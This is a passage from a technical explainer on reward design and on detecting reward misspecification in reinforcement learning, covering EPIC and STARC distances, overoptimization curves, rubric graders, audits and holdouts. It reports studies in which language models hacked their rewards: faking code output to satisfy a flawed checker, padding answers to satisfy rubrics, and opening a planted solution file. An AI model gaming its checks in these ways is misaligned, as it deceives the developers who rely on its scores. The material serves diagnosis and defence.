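Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic penalty can teach an untrained agent never to move. They suggest starting from a reasonably good policy or raising the penalty gradually. A designer who raises it gradually should treat the low early penalty as temporary shaping and keep the true reward written down separately.

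The reviewers were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, meaning that they rewarded ways of driving that the designer thought would help, such as staying in the center of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The reviewers studied ten papers closely, including eight of these 13. None of the eight separated its shaping from its true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

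The review also recommends checking for overlapping attributes. If a reward has one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, it counts damage to the car twice. This is similar to the double counting that comes from adding up values, but it happens within a single step.

For a larger set of runs, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, it is

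(pairs ordered as people order them − pairs ordered the other way) / all pairs

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) bases the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on a standard measure of agreement between rankings, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives a version that allows for ties. The coefficient scores a reward and a discount factor together, which is useful here because many substitutions do harm only when the optimizer sums over later steps.

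The coefficient reveals the mistake only if the runs include bad behavior that Q scores above good behavior. In the corridor, people would presumably prefer walking straight to the goal over pausing once in state 3, and pausing once over waiting there until a 50-step limit. The true reward gives these runs 0.81, 0.73 and 0, so the coefficient is 1. With Q as the reward, they get 2.43, 3.08 and 8.9, so the coefficient is −1. But if the only bad run is one that stands in state 1 for three steps, Q gives it 1.98, less than the 2.43 for the direct route, and the coefficient is 1.

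*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient instead of training a policy, partly because training is expensive and partly because the coefficient covers all the runs, not only the ones that score highest. But a measure that covers all the runs can hide a mistake among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a reward orders 100 runs exactly as people do, except that it puts the worst run first. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is 0.96, but an optimizer would choose the worst run. A developer should therefore check the top few runs as well as the coefficient.

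Small samples are another problem. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the coefficient reliably indicated success only when the set of preferences was large enough. The full set for that test had 400 preferences, while the project's main experiments had collected 10 per round for at most four rounds.

### Why a small error can still be a large mistake

In a benchmark, the developer often has the true reward and can compare a learned one with it directly. But the average difference between the two is a misleading measure, as *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains. Multiplying a reward by 100 makes the difference huge but doesn't change which policies are best. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are very close but rank policies in opposite orders.

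Another problem with measuring accuracy on recorded data is that the optimizer changes which situations come up. Suppose a learned reward for the corridor is exact on 999 of 1,000 recorded steps, and on the remaining step it gives 0.2 instead of 0 for staying in state 1. The average error is only 0.0002. But under this reward, staying in state 1 forever earns 2, compared with 0.81 for walking to the goal, so the best policy repeats the one step that the model got wrong.

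Gleave and colleagues deliberately built a reward like this. Their agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The "Mirage" reward matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the goal. They measured the distance from the true reward to both Mirage and a reward learned from preferences, using steps from three sources. Their distance measure, EPIC, runs from 0 to 1, and the table shows it multiplied by 1,000.

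| Source of the steps | Mirage | Learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 17 | 69 |
| An expert | 0.05 | 100 |
| A mixture of the two | 397 | 57 |

Mirage looks better than the reward from preferences when both are judged on random actions or on the expert's steps alone. But the agent trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the agent trained on the reward from preferences. Only the mixture went around the wall and strayed from the goal often enough to reach the bad spot.

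### Distances that ignore harmless differences

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, first removes any shaping from both rewards. It replaces each step's reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where the capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Raising the potential of a state changes the first term and the average by opposite amounts, so the potential cancels. EPIC then measures the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps:

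distance = √( (1 − correlation) / 2 )

Rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale have a distance of 0, and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

EPIC also ignores an added constant. This is correct for the endless, discounted tasks in Gleave's theory, but it can hide the mistake that keeps the corridor agent from finishing. If a program adds 0.2 to every output of the reward function, the EPIC distance between the original and changed rewards is 0, even though the best policy has changed. A developer can avoid this by including steps after the end of the episode in the comparison, with their reward fixed at 0.

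A small EPIC distance guarantees that the agent loses little return, as long as the chosen steps cover what the best policies do. But the guarantee can be very loose. Even in the corridor, with all combinations of states and actions equally likely, the limit on lost return can be as much as 7,680 times the distance, multiplied by the size of the rewards.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version replaces each reward with

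average of [ R + γV(next state) ] − V(current state)

where V is the value function of some fixed policy under that reward. This is the action's advantage under the fixed policy, so STARC compares two rewards by comparing the advantages they produce. It then puts both on the same scale and measures how far apart they are. An exact optimal advantage used as a reward has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward, as it should, because it differs only by shaping.

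Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. A small distance also guarantees that the worst-case loss of return is small relative to the gap between the best and worst available returns, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. The EPIC distance, by contrast, can be small even when the agent loses most of the return it could have had, and it can be above 0 for two rewards that put all policies in the same order.

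In practice, STARC improves on EPIC by less than the difference in theory might suggest. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC correlated at 0.78 with the return lost, and the comparable version of STARC at 0.86. On a simulated robot arm, where the researchers had to estimate the distance from samples, STARC put five rewards in the expected order. But it estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 between exact opposites. The estimates were useful for ranking rewards, but a developer couldn't have used a fixed cutoff to accept or reject one.

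Recent evidence on EPIC is less encouraging. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied methods that repeatedly revise a reward to train better simulated robots. The policies improved, but the rewards didn't move closer to the benchmark's own. EPIC distance had almost no correlation with benchmark scores across tasks (−0.08 in one set of tasks and +0.08 in another). These results are consistent with the theory, because the sampled steps came from a competent policy, the same kind of narrow sample that missed Mirage, and a reward can differ from the benchmark's and still be easier to learn from.

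Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare with, so the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for data sets that include one. Gleave and colleagues suggest that developers without a true reward could compare rewards learned by different methods and trust the largest group that agrees. That could catch random errors, but it is weak protection against mistaking another quantity for a reward. If every method assumes that people judge clips by reward when they judge by regret, the methods can all learn the same advantage and therefore agree.

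### Errors that pass these checks

A score can be the right kind of number and still predict the wrong event. For example, a feed might pick posts by their predicted chance of getting a reply. There are no steps to add up, and adding a constant to the prediction or rescaling it doesn't change which posts are picked. The score passes every corridor test. Asking in writing what the score estimates is the only check here that can catch the mistake, and only if someone then asks whether replies are what people want. Similarly, a driving reward that leaves out passengers' comfort gives smooth and violent braking the same score.

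Hand-made runs cover only the bad behavior that somebody thought of, and few people would have thought to test a math checker with a single opening bracket. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages unwanted behavior. It suggests using programs that search for dangerous traffic situations as a first step toward automating the check.

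A reward function can also pass in one environment and fail in another. Suppose the corridor is slippery and a move forward from state 1 succeeds half the time. One reward function gives 0 whether or not the move succeeds, and another gives 1 for arriving in state 2 and −1 for slipping. Both average 0 per attempt, so they give the same Q-values and the same best policies. On a drier floor, where the move succeeds 90% of the time, the second function averages 0.8, and the agent does better by shuttling between states 1 and 2 than by finishing.

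Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can be extreme. Suppose a developer learns a reward from Q-values, or from anything computed from them, such as an expert's policy. For every action whose possible outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, the reward's average there could be any number and still fit the data. Rewards that depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads, don't have this particular problem.

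Finally, most of these checks concern the best policy, which a training algorithm may never find. In Setlur and colleagues' experiment, using the strong prover's Q failed only because of sampling a few steps at a time, so a test that solved for the result exactly would have missed the problem.

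## Which checks can find the mistake once training has begun?

When a model behaves badly during training, a developer needs to know whether the cause is an estimation error or the substitution of an estimate for a reward, because better estimates fix only the first problem.

### Replacing the score and keeping its role

In the replacement test, the developer replaces the learned score with an exact version of the same quantity, changes nothing else and trains again. If the bad behavior persists, the score is the wrong kind of quantity to optimize. Otherwise, the learned score was inaccurate.

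Suppose one team rewards the agent in the corridor with learned state values of 0.78, 0.93 and 0.97, and the agent waits in state 3. It still waits there when the team replaces the learned values with the exact ones. Another team uses a learned estimate of the true reward that mistakenly gives 0.2 for staying in state 1, so its agent waits in state 1. When that team switches to the exact reward, staying earns nothing and the agent walks to the goal.

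| Score used as the reward | Learned version | Exact version | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Waits in state 3 | Waits in state 3 | Wrong kind of quantity |
| Step reward | Waits in state 1 | Walks to the goal | Inaccurate score |
| Optimal advantage, learned with an extra 0.2 | Never finishes | Walks to the goal | Inaccurate score |

Collecting more comparisons between clips of equal length won't remove the arbitrary constant from a learned advantage. It also helps to keep the learned score and change how it is used. An agent that picks the action with the largest learned advantage walks to the goal, whatever the constant.

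The replacement has to measure the same thing as the original. Switching from learned values to the exact step reward would also fix the first agent, but the developer wouldn't know whether the improvement came from greater accuracy or from measuring a different quantity. The new run should also start from the original model. An agent that has learned to always wait never reaches the goal, so even a perfect reward may give it nothing to learn from.

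Few real tasks have an exact score, but many have a much more accurate one that takes too many resources for routine use. For a scorer of math steps, a developer could estimate each step's chance of success from several hundred completions instead of eight, without another training run. If a padded solution still gets a higher total than a plain one under the better estimates, retraining the scorer won't remove the incentive to pad.

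Training a model twice and changing only the tests that determine the reward gives stronger evidence. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the two versions finished only 0.20 points apart on new tasks. The generated tests corrected the measurement of progress but barely changed what the model learned, at least in runs of 400 steps.

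Replacing the score only some of the time can give a misleading answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python." The models learned to write imitation computer code with made-up results, and their accuracy collapsed. Using a perfect checker on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, while using it on every second step prevented it. A developer who had tried only one step in ten might have wrongly concluded that the checker's errors weren't the cause.

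### Tracking a second measure

A developer can also track a measure that is not used in training. If the trained score keeps rising while the other measure stalls or falls, something is wrong.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of this pattern. Human judgments were too expensive to collect on the scale the researchers needed, so they used a large "gold" scoring model in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

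They described the gold score with two formulas:

picking the best of n answers: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the gain disappears. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the best of n answers reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5, and the gain is gone by d = 5. The researchers chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

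*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length doesn't prevent the decline. The curves are less useful for deciding when to stop training in a new project. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study varied the amount of preference data but gave no explicit law for its effect.

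The gold model and the proxies measured the same kind of quantity, so this experiment could reveal only inaccuracy. A second measure can catch a substitution only if it is closer to what the developer wants. In the corridor, tracking exact state values would be useless, because the average value per step is highest when the agent waits in state 3. Counting how often the agent reaches the goal would show the problem immediately.

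### A panel of judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked a second measure for models that answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as mentioning a particular side effect. A grading model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned. For the second measure, three stronger models from different companies used the same rubrics to grade answers to 300 test questions every 25 training steps.

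The researchers measured what share, by weight, of the criteria the training grader had started crediting was rejected by all three judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward. HealthBench, a separate medical test, confirmed that training with the weak grader was doing harm. The model's score there peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the weak grader's reward showed no sign of this decline.

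Comparing the two graders also serves as a replacement test. Judges who didn't see the rubrics rated the trained models' overall quality below the original model's. In medicine, the drop was 2.26 points on a seven-point scale with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it was 1.65 and 0.31. Inaccurate grading therefore explains much of the damage, but some remained with the strong grader.

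The rubrics probably explain much of the rest. About 90% of their weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and very little penalized errors or irrelevant material. Even with the strong grader, the medical model's answers became more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions, while the same judges without the rubrics preferred the original on 78.4%. Even perfect grading would only count the criteria an answer satisfies, not measure its overall quality.

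Running three judges is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs none. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the model learned to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It could save a developer many calls to the judges, but it can't find flaws in the rubric.

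A panel also gives fewer independent judgments than it has judges. If three judges each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers, all three will accept the same bad answer only 0.1% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models used as judges provided the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

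Developers can plant shortcuts and detect their use without a second judge. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave models text games with a simulated file system. In some games, a hidden file contained the solution, and a program recorded whether the model opened it. Across 12 models and four kinds of shortcut, the models took a shortcut in 17.2% of runs on average. The detection is exact, but it covers only the shortcuts the developer planted.

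### Why credit for bad work does more damage

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true score of every output. A 4-billion-parameter model had to name the features of a request that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can find every smallest set of features that determines a decision. The true score rewards naming those features and no others.

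They trained the model for 150 steps on either the true score or a flawed one, while computing the true score of every output. The model started at 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Score used in training | True score afterward |
|---|---|
| True score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
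| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| True score with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| True score under outdated rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| A language model's judgment of the named features | 0.865 |

The model was rewarded for naming enough features to settle a decision, and it learned to name too many. In one late example, it named eight features when three settled the decision. Naming almost every feature is nearly always enough, but it makes a poor explanation. The program computed the score exactly, so there was no estimation error to fix.

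Two things predicted the damage: how often a score preferred the worse of two explanations, and the share of training steps that carried any signal. The loss was roughly

1.81 × error rate × share of steps with a signal

for scores that were too generous on average, and 0.77 times the same product for scores that were too harsh. With an error rate of 20% and a signal on half the steps, the formulas give a loss of about 0.18 for a generous score and 0.08 for a harsh one.

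If a checker accepts some bad work, a model can learn to produce it. Each time it does, training makes that work more common, which brings more unearned credit. If the checker's only mistake is rejecting some good work, every reward still goes to a right answer, so the errors mostly waste training. Egashira and colleagues tried an extreme case in which the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese, and another learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words. Both went on to improve at arithmetic.

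In a second implementation, generous scores again did more damage per error, by a factor of 3.2 compared with 2.3 in the first, but the uncertainty range was 1.0 to 10.5. The "enough features" score did much less damage in the second implementation, 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218, and Arunkumar and colleagues couldn't explain why.

Accepting bad answers and rejecting good ones differ less in their effects when the errors are random and a model can't learn to trigger them. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), wrongly accepting 10% of bad answers lowered a small model's average accuracy from 48.4% to 46.8%, and wrongly rejecting 10% of good ones lowered it to 47.8%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that a checker with high recall but lower precision gave worse training results than a larger checker, but cautions that its single runs don't establish that false acceptances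 are inherently worse.

### Signs to look for in the logs

Many substitutions change behavior in a recognizable way, so logging that behavior can suggest which one to test for.

| Sign | Substitution to suspect |
|---|---|
| Episodes run to the time limit, even if the task succeeds | A value, Q or always-positive confidence added up as a reward |
| Solutions gain steps that contribute nothing | Step scores added up |
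| The agent repeats a loop of actions | A learned advantage or a person's praise added up |
| Text becomes repetitive | Average log-probability or low token entropy used as a reward |
| Episodes end early, or answers become very short or empty | An always-negative score added up, or the minimum step score used as the reward |
| Answers to the same problem become nearly identical | The model's own confidence or majority answer used as a reward |
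| Lists, disclaimers or other stylistic habits spread | A preference score used as an amount of good |
| New outputs with a score of 0.9 succeed much less than 90% of the time | A classifier's confidence used outside the conditions where it was reliable |

The logs have to count the unit being padded, which may not be words. In the first run with the "enough features" score, the number of words per explanation fell from 65 to 57 while the number of named features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, so a developer tracking only length would have missed the problem. Combined scores can also hide padding. On real access rules, the padding model had the best combined score for precision and recall of any version tested, because it named nearly every relevant feature, even though it also named many irrelevant ones.

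These signs can also have ordinary causes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a first training run on a number puzzle in which every attempt failed because it hit the length limit. Allowing longer attempts fixed the problem. A developer should check length limits and answer formats before concluding that the score is at fault.

Calibration needs to be checked repeatedly on fresh outputs, because a scorer's accuracy can change as the model improves. *Checking the Checkers* reports a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The survey also describes a scorer of reasoning steps for which 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when the answers were rephrased. Rephrasing a sample of answers and scoring them again is an easy way to look for that problem.

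### Auditing a sample

Training logs alone can't guarantee that anyone will notice when a checker accepts wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two situations with the same checker. In one, every accepted answer is right, and in the other, some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves identical records. An alarm based only on those records would go off equally often in both.

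The warning signs still work because people have knowledge that the checker lacks, such as that an empty answer can't solve a math problem. An answer that looks reasonable can still be wrong, so someone has to verify it.

Moya and colleagues tested how many such labels a small language model needed. The model had to turn six digits into twelve using a table, but the checker checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. At the start, the checker accepted 69.5% of the model's answers, and 30.5% of all answers were right. After ordinary training, it accepted 99.4%, and 2.2% of all answers were right.

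The researchers then audited a random sample of accepted answers and used the results to make the errors less likely. Auditing every accepted answer took about 293 labels per run and raised accuracy to 97.2%. Auditing a quarter of them took 72 labels and raised accuracy to 95.2%, about 97% of the improvement from auditing them all. When the researchers audited only a quarter, they counted each error four times to account for errors in the unchecked answers.

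Seventy-two audits will not always be enough. In this case, more than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, and copying the hint was an easy error to find. If only 1% of accepted answers are wrong, 72 random audits have about a 52% chance of including any of them. At 0.1%, the chance is 7%. If n random audits find no errors, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 audits with no errors.

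Auditors also need to judge whether the agent did what the developer wanted over the whole episode. If they only checked whether the value estimates in the corridor were accurate, they would approve every one while the agent waited forever.

The labels may also need checking. When a program passed the original tests but failed the larger set, Zhang didn't assume the larger set was right. An audit of all 2,821 such programs that earned a reward in the main experiment confirmed that about 48% were wrong.

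### Leaving some people out at random

For decisions about people, a developer can measure an action's effect with a randomized holdout, which withholds the action from some of the selected people at random. In the earlier example of gifts to customers, 79% of unhappy customers would leave if they received a gift and 80% if they didn't, so the holdout would show that the gifts have almost no effect on these customers. To learn that undecided customers are better targets, the company would also have to send gifts to a random sample of customers with lower scores.

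Large effects are fairly easy to detect. With 100 undecided customers in each group, the expected difference between 30% and 15% leaving is about 2.6 times its standard error. For the one-point effect on unhappy customers to reach twice its standard error, each group would need about 13,000 people. But about 400 in each group would be enough to show that the effect is nowhere near 15 points.

The comparison has to use the outcome that matters. A social network that compared two feeds by their number of replies would favor angry posts again, so it should ask people which feed they want.

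Holdouts also harm the people left out when the action helps. A hospital can't ethically withhold a treatment that doctors know works just to test a forecast. But when doctors are unsure whether a treatment works, or there isn't enough of it for everyone, choosing at random who gets it can provide evidence without leaving more people out.

### What a penalty for changing the model can do

The usual penalty for moving a model far from its starting point can limit the damage from a bad score, but the score still favors the same behavior. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn this may depend on the training settings.

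Suppose the agent in the corridor starts in state 3, gets exact values as its reward and has a 50-step limit. Finishing at once earns 1, and waiting until the limit earns about 9.95. The agent initially waits in one run out of 1,000 and finishes at once in the rest. The best policy under the penalty waits in 0.6% of runs when the penalty weight β is 5, and in 88% when β is 1. The stronger penalty makes the agent look well behaved even though waiting still earns more.

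Moya and colleagues give a limit on how much harm such a penalty allows. If training starts at the reference model and follows the exact gradient, the share of accepted errors among all answers can't change by more than

√( (1 − initial acceptance rate) / (2β) )

If 70% of answers are accepted at the start, the limit is about 39 percentage points for β = 1 and 12 points for β = 10. The penalty limits the size of a change in either direction, so it restrains improvements as well as errors. If the starting model already makes many errors that the checker accepts, the penalty also makes them harder to remove through training.
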